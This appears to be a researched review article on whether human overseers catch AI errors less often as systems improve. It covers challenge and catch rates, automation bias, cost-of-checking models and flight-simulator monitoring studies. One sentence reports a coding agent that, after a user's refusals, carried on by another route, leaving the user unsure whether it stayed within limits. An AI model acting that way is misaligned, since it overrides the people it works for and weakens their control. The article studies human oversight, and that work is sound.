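# Do human overseers stop challenging AI systems as those systems grow more capable?

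## What counts as challenging an AI, and how it is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and AI coding tools ask users to approve certain actions before carrying them out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautioned that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself ensure a better outcome. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, made the same point about AI agents, which carry out many steps with little direction. Better AI could make oversight less effective, because a person who almost never finds a mistake has less reason to look for one.

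When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, a police officer asks her a series of questions and enters the answers into VioGén, a program that rates her risk from none to extreme. Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

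Some of the outcomes are consistent with the officers having stopped thinking for themselves. About 8% of the women with a negligible-risk score and 14% of those with a low-risk score reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the victims had one of those two scores. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025. But Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared tools of this type, calls VioGén "among the best things available" in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officers who usually follow a good tool may protect more women than officers who follow their hunches. A low score also means only that further harm is unlikely, so a later assault does not prove that the score was wrong.

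The 95% acceptance rate doesn't show how well a reviewer catches errors. If a system errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer objects to exactly those, the acceptance rate is 95%. It is also 95% if the system errs in 20% of cases and the reviewer objects to one output in twenty at random, but this reviewer lets 19 of every 20 errors through.

### The basic measures

An overseer, or reviewer, is a person with the job and the authority to accept, change or reject what an AI produces or proposes. To challenge the AI is to reject, correct, question or interrupt it. A radiologist who overrules a scan-reading tool challenges it, and so does a programmer who stops a coding agent halfway to ask what it is doing.

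| Term | Meaning | What a researcher needs in order to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate | Share of all the AI's outputs that the overseer challenges | A record of the overseer's decisions |
| Catch rate | Share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer challenges | The decisions, and knowledge of which outputs were wrong |
| False challenge rate | Share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer wrongly challenges | The same |
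| Scrutiny | Effort spent examining an output | Time taken, information opened, tests run |
| Deference | Accepting the AI's output in place of one's own judgement | The overseer's own answer, given before seeing the AI's |

Much of the research literature describes these quantities in terms of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, so an over-reliance rate of 30% is a catch rate of 70%. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured at least one of these, and kept 22 of 729 search results. They excluded several studies that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Someone who accepts everything a very accurate system proposes will score well on agreement and get good results without exercising any judgement.

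Deference is hard to measure because a reviewer who agrees with the AI might have reached the same answer alone. In most experiments, people therefore give their own answer first, then see the AI's, then make a final decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formula for the "switch fraction", which is the number of decisions in which the person switched to the AI's answer divided by the number in which the two initially disagreed. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a continuous version, the "weight of advice". Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55 has moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.75.

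Neither number shows whether the person was right to change their answer. *Knowing About Knowing* therefore measures how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The second measure is similar to a catch rate but narrower, because it leaves out AI errors that the person would also have made alone.

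### Why a falling challenge rate can mislead

Take a reviewer who catches 70% of an AI's errors and wrongly objects to 5% of its correct outputs. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h the catch rate and f the false challenge rate, then the challenge rate C is

C = h × e + f × (1 − e)

When the AI errs in 10% of cases, C is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 11.5%. When it errs in 1% of cases, C is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.65%. Over 10,000 outputs the counts look like this:

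| | AI errs in 10% of cases | AI errs in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 700 | 70 |
| Errors missed | 300 | 30 |
| Correct outputs wrongly challenged | 450 | 495 |
| All challenges | 1,150 | 565 |
| Challenge rate | 11.5% | 5.65% |

The challenge rate has halved, although the reviewer is exactly as vigilant as before. Anyone who depends on the work is better off, since a tenth as many errors get through. But the reviewer's job has become less rewarding, because only 12% of objections to the stronger AI are justified, compared with 61% for the weaker one. A reviewer who hears about the outcomes might reasonably start to wonder whether objecting is worth the trouble.

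The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell why a challenge rate changed. A fall from 11.5% to 8% could mean that the AI's error rate dropped from 10% to about 4.6% while the reviewer held steady, or that the AI's error rate stayed the same while the reviewer's catch rate halved to 35%. A log of approvals and rejections would look the same in both cases.

### Automation bias and complacency

Two older terms from research on aircraft and industrial control describe forms a loss of vigilance might take. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than the task requires because it usually works. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. The psychologist Skitka illustrated both with a simple flight simulation in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick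 while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions.

An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a gauge moves into its red zone, the aid gives no alert, and the student presses nothing. The aid gave no alert on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. A commission error is following a machine's wrong recommendation. For example, the aid calls for an action that the gauges or the map show to be mistaken, and the student does it anyway. Students did this on an average of 3.92 of six occasions, even though they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

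Despite these errors, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. They also guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so it is hard to blame their omissions on an inflated opinion of it.

Complacency is harder to establish because the word implies a standard for how much checking the task required. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out such a standard for a flight simulation in which a machine handled one of several tasks. By that standard, participants with constantly reliable automation spread their attention inefficiently. But they became more efficient with time, which does not fit the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring. A busy operator who rarely checks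 a dependable system may have other tasks that need attention more. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise describes complacency as occurring when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

### Three hypotheses

If people challenge AI systems less as the systems improve, the simplest explanation is that there are fewer errors to challenge. Under this fewer-errors hypothesis, scrutiny, the catch rate and the false challenge rate all stay the same, as in the worked example.

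Under the fading-scrutiny hypothesis, reviewers also look less closely, so the catch rate falls along with the error rate. Challenges become rarer than the AI's improvement alone would explain.

A third possibility is persistent resistance, in which reviewers keep overriding the AI even after it has become better than they are, and replace good answers with bad ones. Evidence for this would be a false challenge rate that stays high, and reviewers and AI together doing worse than the AI alone.

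Different hypotheses may fit different people, or the same person on different tasks. Results also don't always get worse when scrutiny declines. In the worked example, the vigilant reviewer of the weaker AI missed 300 errors in 10,000 outputs, while a reviewer who approved all of the stronger AI's outputs unread would miss only 100. But the second reviewer would provide no protection if the AI got worse, or if a few of those 100 errors were catastrophic.

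### Unwilling or unable

Some reviewers fail to challenge an error because they are unwilling. A reasonable look would reveal the problem, but they are in a hurry, fear blame for the delay, or prefer to trust the system. Others are unable because they lack the skill, the screen does not show what they need, or an objection would change nothing.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. Two concern ability: the power to affect the system or its consequences, and enough knowledge of the situation. A third, which they call fitting intentions, concerns willingness. The fourth, self-control, falls somewhere between ability and willingness. Their example is a person monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that any normal mind would wander. Gaube, Langer and colleagues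 (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also distinguish an overseer's willingness to intervene from authority and skill.

Accounts from people who use coding agents describe both kinds of failure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, they approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on their files (some reports involve both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so reading the prompt carefully would not have helped. In the 80 reports, the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session, so these cases do not clearly show unwillingness to review. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had trouble controlling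 the agent instead. After several refusals, it carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limit.

Progress in AI may itself reduce overseers' ability to catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an overseer of older systems checked a single prediction or risk score, while an overseer of an agent faces long text or code with no single correct answer, plus intermediate steps that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in such work even if they try as hard as ever.

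Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out faint signals from noise, can help separate reluctance to object from inability to spot errors, though only partly. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how much evidence they want before objecting. Under the theory's standard assumptions, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and objects to 5% of correct outputs could grow more reluctant without losing any sensitivity, and end up catching about 44% of errors and objecting to about 1% of correct outputs. A reviewer who lost half of that sensitivity but still objected to 5% of correct outputs would catch about 29% of errors.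 Both catch fewer errors, but only the reluctant reviewer also makes fewer false objections. Someone who barely glances at the work loses sensitivity too, so distinguishing carelessness from inability also requires data on how closely reviewers check the outputs.

People working with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet their mistakes often come mostly from accepting its wrong answers, which suggests that they follow it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this conflict by dividing the shortfall from an ideal decision-maker's score into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions, even if the overall frequency is right. Urging people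 to trust the AI more, or less, can fix only the reliance loss.

### What each kind of study can measure

In an experiment, the researcher knows which outputs are wrong and can calculate the catch rate and the false challenge rate directly. The researcher can also show everyone the same outputs and vary only what they believe about the AI. However, experiments are less like real work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Experiments also make it hard to study rare errors. If a system errs in 1% of cases, a participant who reviews 50 outputs will see an average of 0.5 errors. To measure a catch rate, the researcher has to recruit many participants or use an AI that errs more often than a good one would.

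Usage records cover real users with something at stake, but usually nobody has marked the outputs as right or wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask to allow a particular action, and reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company acknowledges that most of the approved actions were probably safe, and users may reject a sound plan because it is not what they wanted. To measure a catch rate, the company had to run a separate experiment that inserted one clearly dangerous command into each tester's session. Some organisations plant known errors in everyday work for the same reason.

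Later events are a limited guide to whether an AI's score was right. If VioGén rates a woman at high risk, the police protect her and no attack follows, then either the score was too high or the protection worked.

Records also don't show overseers' motives. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A high approval rate is therefore more informative alongside a measure of scrutiny. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has asked for active review that is more than "a token gesture". According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wants organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The law may then treat their decisions as fully automated.

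## Theory: when checking an AI is worth the effort

A reviewer with limited time has to decide which outputs to examine. Suppose an AI errs in a share e of cases, a check has a chance d of finding an error if there is one, a missed error costs L, and a check costs c. Checking an output then saves e × d × L on average, so it pays when

e × d × L > c

Suppose a company loses $2,000 for every error it misses. A check costs $10 in reviewer time and finds 70% of errors. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the average check saves $70. At 1% it saves $14, still more than its cost. Below an error rate of about 0.7%, a check saves less than $10, so the company is better off accepting the AI's work unchecked.

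The rule assumes that checking does no harm. If reviewers also reject 5% of correct outputs, and each false challenge wastes $100 of work, checking is worth the effort only when the error rate is above about 1.1%.

In practice, a reviewer can also look at an output more than once. Suppose each look costs $10, has a 70% chance of finding an error that earlier looks missed, and never leads to a false challenge. Each look that finds nothing makes it less likely that the output is wrong, and the reviewer stops once that likelihood drops below 0.7%. With a weak AI, the likelihood starts higher, so the reviewer looks more times before stopping.

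| AI's error rate | Looks per output | Catch rate | Errors missed in 10,000 outputs | Total cost of looks and missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up to 3 | 97% | 27 | $338,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 70% | 30 | $160,000 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 50 | $100,000 |

More errors go uncaught with the best AI in the table than with any other, because nobody checks its work. It is also the cheapest for the company, because reviewers' time would cost more than the errors they would catch. So when an AI makes fewer errors, it can be sensible to catch a smaller share of them, even if the number of missed errors goes up.

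### What changes as the AI improves

A more capable AI can change the other three quantities as well as the error rate. Its remaining mistakes may be subtler, which lowers d. Its outputs may be longer and more technical, which raises c. People also give a better AI more important work, which raises L.

Suppose the company's AI improves until its error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. On the old task, a check now saves $7 on average but costs $10, so it isn't worth doing. But the company also starts using the AI on its payment software, where an error costs $50,000, and a check costs $60 and finds 40% of errors. A check there saves $100 on average, so reviewers should keep checking that work even though the AI makes errors a tenth as often as before.

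If a check of the payment software found only 20% of errors, it would save an average of $50 but cost $60. Reviewers would be right to stop checking, but the work wouldn't be safe, because the AI's errors would still cost the company an average of $250 per output. The company should find a better way of checking or stop using the AI on that software.

The person who decides whether to check may also have different interests from the people an error would hurt. A reviewer who bears the time and tedium of checking, c, but not the loss from a missed error, L, will stop checking too early. If a missed error costs the company $2,000 but costs the reviewer only $200 in blame or lost bonus, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only when the error rate is above about 7%, ten times the company's threshold of 0.7%. Between those rates, the reviewer skips checks that the company would want. A reviewer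 who gets all the blame for errors and none for delays may instead check too much.

Reviewers also have to estimate e, the AI's error rate, and a short run of good results is weak evidence about rare errors. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.7%, a reviewer whose checks find 70% of errors would need to check about 600 outputs in a row without finding an error. Someone who stops checking after 50 clean outputs has too little evidence for that conclusion, and may not notice if the AI later gets worse or moves to harder work. An occasional check can be worth making for this information even when the simple rule doesn't justify it.

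*Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on aviation and industrial safety, describes a case of this kind of guessing that involved no AI. In May 2015 a team of British track workers had a near miss with a train near Doncaster. They had walked back from their work site without incident earlier that day with trains still running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. The article also covers a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to stop calling such behaviour complacent and ask whether people failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Under the checking rule, people who failed to see the risk have underestimated e or L, while those who accepted it have the right numbers and have decided that the check isn't worth c.

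### Dell'Acqua's model of effort and AI quality

The checking rule uses an average error rate, but many AI systems indicate how confident they are in each case. A reviewer can then check the doubtful cases and accept the others without checking. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models this choice for recruiters who screen job applicants with an AI's help.

An applicant is either good (q = 1) or bad (q = 0), and the chance of a good one is p. The AI gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1. Good applicants tend to get high scores and bad ones low scores, with these probability densities:

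f(s) = a s^(a−1) if the applicant is good

f(s) = a (1 − s)^(a−1) if the applicant is bad

The number a is the AI's precision. When a = 1, all scores are equally likely for both kinds of applicant, so the score is useless. As a grows, good applicants' scores cluster near 1 and bad applicants' near 0, and in the limit the AI is always right.

A recruiter who sees the score can use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that the applicant is good:

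P(q = 1 | s) = p s^(a−1) / [p s^(a−1) + (1 − p)(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter receives a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. They can follow the AI without effort, or make an effort that reveals the truth with certainty but lowers their payoff by C, which is between 0 and 1/2. Making the effort guarantees a payoff of 1 − C, while following the AI gives an expected payoff equal to the chance that it is right. The recruiter therefore makes the effort only when the AI leaves enough doubt, which means that P(q = 1 | s) lies between C and 1 − C.

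For example, if half the applicants are good and investigating takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a correct decision (p = 0.5, C = 0.1), the recruiter investigates unless the AI leaves them at least 90% sure. When an applicant scores 0.8 and the AI's precision is 2, the chance that the applicant is good is 80%, so the recruiter investigates. With a precision of 3, the same score gives a 94% chance, and the recruiter accepts it without investigating.

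The next table applies this to all scores. The last column gives the total loss from effort and wrong decisions, where each wrong decision counts as 1.

| Precision a | AI alone is right | Cases the recruiter checks | Catch rate | Joint error rate | Total cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 96% | 1.0% | 90 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 87.5% | 1.6% | 56 |
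| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 79% | 0.7% | 16 |

When the AI improves from 75% to 87.5% accuracy, the recruiter and the AI together make more mistakes, because the recruiter checks half as many cases. Joint accuracy follows a U shape as the AI improves. It is perfect when the AI is useless and the recruiter does everything, lower in between, and perfect when the AI never errs. In this example, it is lowest when the AI alone is right about 85% of the time.

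The catch rate keeps falling as the AI improves, as the fading-scrutiny hypothesis predicts. But these recruiters know exactly how good the AI is and respond in their own best interest, so the fall isn't due to laziness or bias. The total cost also falls at every step. Raising the AI's precision from 2 to 3 adds about 6 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases but avoids nearly 400 investigations, each costing a tenth as much as a wrong decision. The effort saved can justify the lower accuracy, unless the people harmed by the extra mistakes get none of the saving.

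The model exaggerates the danger because Dell'Acqua assumes that effort brings perfect accuracy, so a recruiter who stops checking a case always gives up a certain right answer. He notes that if effort were imperfect, accuracy would follow a J-shaped curve, dipping at first and then rising above its starting point. Suppose an investigation gives the right answer 95% of the time and the recruiter goes by its result. With the other numbers unchanged, the joint error rates at precisions of 1, 2, 3 and 5 become 5.0%, 5.8%, 4.2% and 1.3%. Lost effort now does only a little harm, and only when the AI is weak, while the best AI leads to much better decisions than the recruiter could make alone.

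The same assumption explains a second result, that algorithm aversion can only improve decisions in the model. Dell'Acqua models algorithm aversion as believing that an AI is less accurate than it is. This belief leads people to investigate more, and investigation always gives the right answer. If the AI's precision is 5 but the recruiter believes it is 3, the joint error rate falls from 0.7% to 0.1%. However, the recruiter checks 24% of cases instead of 10%, and the total cost per 1,000 cases rises from 16 to about 25. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that his set-up rules out overconfident people who override an AI that is more accurate than they are, so it can't be used to test the persistent-resistance hypothesis.

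Overestimating the AI's precision does more damage. If the precision is 3 and the recruiter believes it is 5, the catch rate drops from 87.5% to 61% and the joint error rate triples to 4.9%. The recruiter's choice is still sensible given that belief. An AI with a better reputation than it deserves can therefore weaken oversight even if the reviewer is just as diligent.

### Whether an employer should want a worse AI

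If a better AI makes people try less, an employer might prefer a worse one. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses the choice of an employer who can let either an employee or an AI make a decision. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants. But the employee can find out how good the options are, which takes effort, and will do so only if they have a reason to.

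An employee who knows that the AI will decide anyway has little to gain from studying the options. Athey and colleagues show that an employer who wants the employee's effort is more likely to leave the decision to the employee, spend less on making the AI reliable, and adopt an AI that may be biased. AI quality and human effort are substitutes here, so more of one tends to bring less of the other. In Dell'Acqua's account the recruiter always has the last word, but people may also stop studying the options because their view no longer counts.

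Deliberately choosing a worse AI makes sense only under fairly narrow conditions: people must be very accurate when they try, their time must be cheap compared with mistakes, and there must be no available AI good enough to get past the dip in accuracy. In the recruiter example, an employer who cared only about accuracy would prefer a precision of 2 to 3, but would prefer 5 to either. An employer who also paid for the recruiters' time would always want the better AI.

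Experiments disagree on how much effort people withdraw. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with a worse one. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that fact-checkers' effort fell, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of better information.

### How often to look at a reliable machine

Recruiters judge one case at a time, but a pilot or control-room operator watches a continuous process and has to decide how often to look at it. The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that looking rarely at a reliable machine can be the best strategy, because each look takes attention away from something else. Even someone who looks as often as they should will miss some faults, so neither infrequent looks nor a missed fault proves complacency. Moray and Inagaki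 objected to the word partly because calling operators complacent blames them, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance).

A simple calculation shows how far this argument can go. Let each glance cost g in lost attention, let faults start at random at a rate r per minute, and let an unnoticed fault cost k per minute. An operator who looks every T minutes will take T/2 minutes on average to notice a fault. The total cost per minute is

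g/T + r × k × T/2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2g / (r × k))

If each glance costs $0.50 (g), an unnoticed fault costs $10 per minute (k), and a fault occurs every 1,000 minutes on average, the operator should look every 10 minutes. If the machine becomes a hundred times as reliable, the operator should look every 100 minutes. The average fault then goes unnoticed for 50 minutes instead of 5 and does ten times the damage, but the total cost of glances and faults falls by 90%.

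Now suppose that faults leave visible signs for only 10 minutes. The operator of the less reliable machine catches all of them, and the operator of the more reliable machine catches one in ten. An experimenter who measured only the catch rate would conclude that the second operator had become dangerously inattentive, when they were following the best schedule for the costs they had in mind. (If a fault becomes irreversible after those 10 minutes, the costs are different and they should look more often.)

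A drop in monitoring is not always justified. In the flight simulation analysed in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, the best pattern of glances was the same however reliable the automation was, so participants who looked less often merely because it was reliable would have been making a mistake.

Moray and Inagaki's argument also depends on whose interests the calculation includes, because a checking schedule that is optimal for the operator may not be optimal for everyone else. A driver who rarely checks a dependable driving system may be making the best use of their own attention while putting pedestrians at risk.

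### Why people miss rare errors more often

Even when people do check an AI's work, they tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Signal detection theory explains why. Most evidence of a mistake is ambiguous, such as an odd phrase in a report or an unusual line of code. How suspicious such evidence should make a reviewer depends on how common errors are.

Suppose a warning sign is ten times as common in wrong outputs as in correct ones. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, an output with that sign has a 53% chance of being wrong. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, the chance is only 9%. The reviewer sees the same sign in both cases but has much less reason to object in the second case.

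In general, a reviewer should object when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a correct one:

((1 − e) / e) × (cost of a false challenge / cost of a missed error)

When e falls from 10% to 1%, the first factor rises from 9 to 99, so the reviewer should require evidence eleven times as strong before objecting, unless missed errors have also become more harmful relative to false challenges.

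The reviewer in the opening example caught 70% of errors and objected to 5% of correct outputs. Under the theory's standard assumptions, that is the best policy for an AI that errs in 10% of cases if a missed error is about 2.7 times as bad as a false challenge. If the AI errs in only 1% of cases, the best policy for the same reviewer, who is just as able to tell errors from correct outputs, is to catch only 28% of errors and object to 0.3% of correct outputs. Over 10,000 outputs from the more accurate AI, this reviewer would miss 72 errors, compared with 30 under the earlier policy, but would make about 30 false challenges instead of 495.

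If missed errors became eleven times as harmful, the reviewer should object as readily as before. Someone reviewing commands that could wipe a company's database should not relax the way someone reviewing meeting summaries can. Reviewers who ignore that difference and become reluctant to object simply because errors are rare will miss the most harmful ones.

Reviewers can also miss errors through inattention. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, identified three ways people come to follow a machine's wrong advice. Some don't check all the relevant information. Some see that the information contradicts the machine but discount it. Others open the right information but don't take it in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of what this third group opened, and for how long, would look normal even though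 they had in effect stopped checking.

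## Flight-simulator and monitoring experiments

Operators of chemical plants, power stations and airliners oversaw reliable machines decades before anyone reviewed an AI's work. By the early 1980s, computers handled much of the routine control, while people monitored them and took over if something went wrong. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement leaves people with work they do badly.

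Bainbridge started from experiments on vigilance, which had found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore have to rely on an automatic alarm to detect rare faults. But someone has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators won't watch it closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. A common remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

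Even an attentive operator would have trouble supervising a computer. Companies install computers because they do the job better than people, and a computer may weigh more factors, faster, than anyone can follow. The operator can't check each decision, only judge whether the results look acceptable. Taking over is also hard for someone out of practice. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which later generations wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

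On this account, both scrutiny and ability decline as machines improve. But Bainbridge also knew of operators who resisted automation. At one plant, managers had to stay overnight because the operators would otherwise turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

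### Watching a machine while doing something else

Bainbridge presented no new experiment, but about a decade later, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested how well people monitor an imperfect machine while doing other work. Twenty-four adults used a computer flight simulation, tracking a target with a joystick and keeping fuel tanks at the right level while an automated system handled four gauges.

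The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block. The automation detected and corrected most of these faults. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

For some participants, the automation detected the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers expected people whose automation was consistent to form an early opinion of it and then stop checking it.

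The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. People with alternating automation caught more than 80% of its failures after the fourth block, while people with constant automation kept catching few. The averages usually quoted from this research are 82% for the alternating group and 33% for the constant group. The constant group watched the gauges less but did no better at tracking or fuel management. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

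People watched less closely when the machine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The experiment did not show that higher reliability makes people complacent, despite this research's reputation for showing that. The two groups with constant reliability did not differ significantly, even though one group's machine failed three and a half times as often as the other's. With 24 people spread over four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

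Applying the quoted averages to the 100 minutes in which the automation was on gives a rough idea of the consequences:

| Automation | Failures to catch | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Constant, 56.25% reliable | 70 | 23 | 47 |
| Alternating between the two | 45 | 37 | 8 |

Operators leave far fewer malfunctions uncorrected with the better of the two constant machines than with the worse one, as the fewer-errors hypothesis predicts. But they leave the fewest with the alternating machine, although it fails more than twice as often as the better constant one. Operators of the alternating machine have seen it get worse, so they have a reason to keep checking it.

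Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same contrast between constant and varying reliability. In an added test, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught failures very efficiently whatever the automation's reliability. The poor monitoring therefore depended on having other work to do. This doesn't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because that limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens, and even the better machine in the 1992 experiment failed about every five minutes.

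A companion experiment in the 1992 report bears on Bainbridge's worry about lost skills. Four times, participants handed one task to the automation for ten minutes and then took it back. While the task was automated, they noticed only 25% to 50% of the small deviations in the automation's work, depending on the task. But they performed about as well after taking the task back as before. Ten minutes is much too short for the kind of decline Bainbridge had in mind, which takes months or years.

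### Machines that rarely fail

Airlines would only accept an automated system that misses far fewer than one malfunction in eight. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) describes two experiments at more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring a display for failures.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies with a manually controlled flight task. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired participants' monitoring, and those with highly reliable systems missed more as they gained experience. Trust rose with reliability, and monitoring worsened as trust rose.

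These results fit the fading-scrutiny hypothesis much better than the 1992 experiment does. They also point to a cause other than trust: the complexity of the monitoring task, which was one of the most important influences on performance. People's results on the more demanding tasks kept declining as they gained experience. If a machine becomes both more reliable and harder to follow, the person monitoring it therefore has two reasons to miss a failure.

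When a simulated system is realistically reliable, researchers have few failures to study. At 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, a system that detects 99% of them fails about once an hour, and one that detects 99.9% fails about once every ten hours. Bailey's second experiment therefore tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. This design can compare groups, but it can't measure one person's catch rate with any precision.

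Other similar simulator experiments also found that the level of reliability matters. In a 1993 study by May and colleagues, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people who monitored without automation. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. The 1992 experiment therefore probably failed to detect an effect of reliability because it was too small. Bagheri and Jamieson reported in 2004 that people monitored less well when nobody had explained the automation's behaviour to them.

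In most of this work, a failure is easy to recognise once someone looks, because a pointer has moved out of its normal range. Gradual deterioration is harder to judge. Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether and when people notice subtle failures that raise no alarm, but researchers still don't know how much reliability a machine must lose before the person watching it reports a failure.

### Pilots who follow wrong instructions

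When the automation failed in the gauge experiments, it gave no signal. Cockpit automation can also recommend the wrong action. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave professional flight crews in a simulator conflicting signs of an engine fire. An electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition recommended shutting down engine 1, but the engine instruments indicated that engine 1 was recovering and that engine 2 had worse damage. Of the crews with this checklist, 75% shut down engine 1, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist.

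The situation was ambiguous, and a quarter of the crews using paper made the mistake without the electronic recommendation. The automation therefore accounts for only 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed without warning and once falsely announced an engine fire. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to remember signs of trouble that they would have expected but that had not been there. A pilot who falsely remembers a confirming instrument reading may sincerely report having checked the instruments.

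The often-quoted error rate of roughly 55% for pilots appears to come from this experiment. It is the average rate of omission errors across a few events in which the researchers had made the automation fail. It is not the share of pilots who made at least one mistake, or an error rate for ordinary flying, where the automation is usually right.

The figure also lacks a baseline, because pilots might have missed some of the same events without automation. Skitka's experiment with 80 students, described earlier, included a group without an automated aid, and the students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than that group did. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) cited this gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design, although the students with the aid did better overall.

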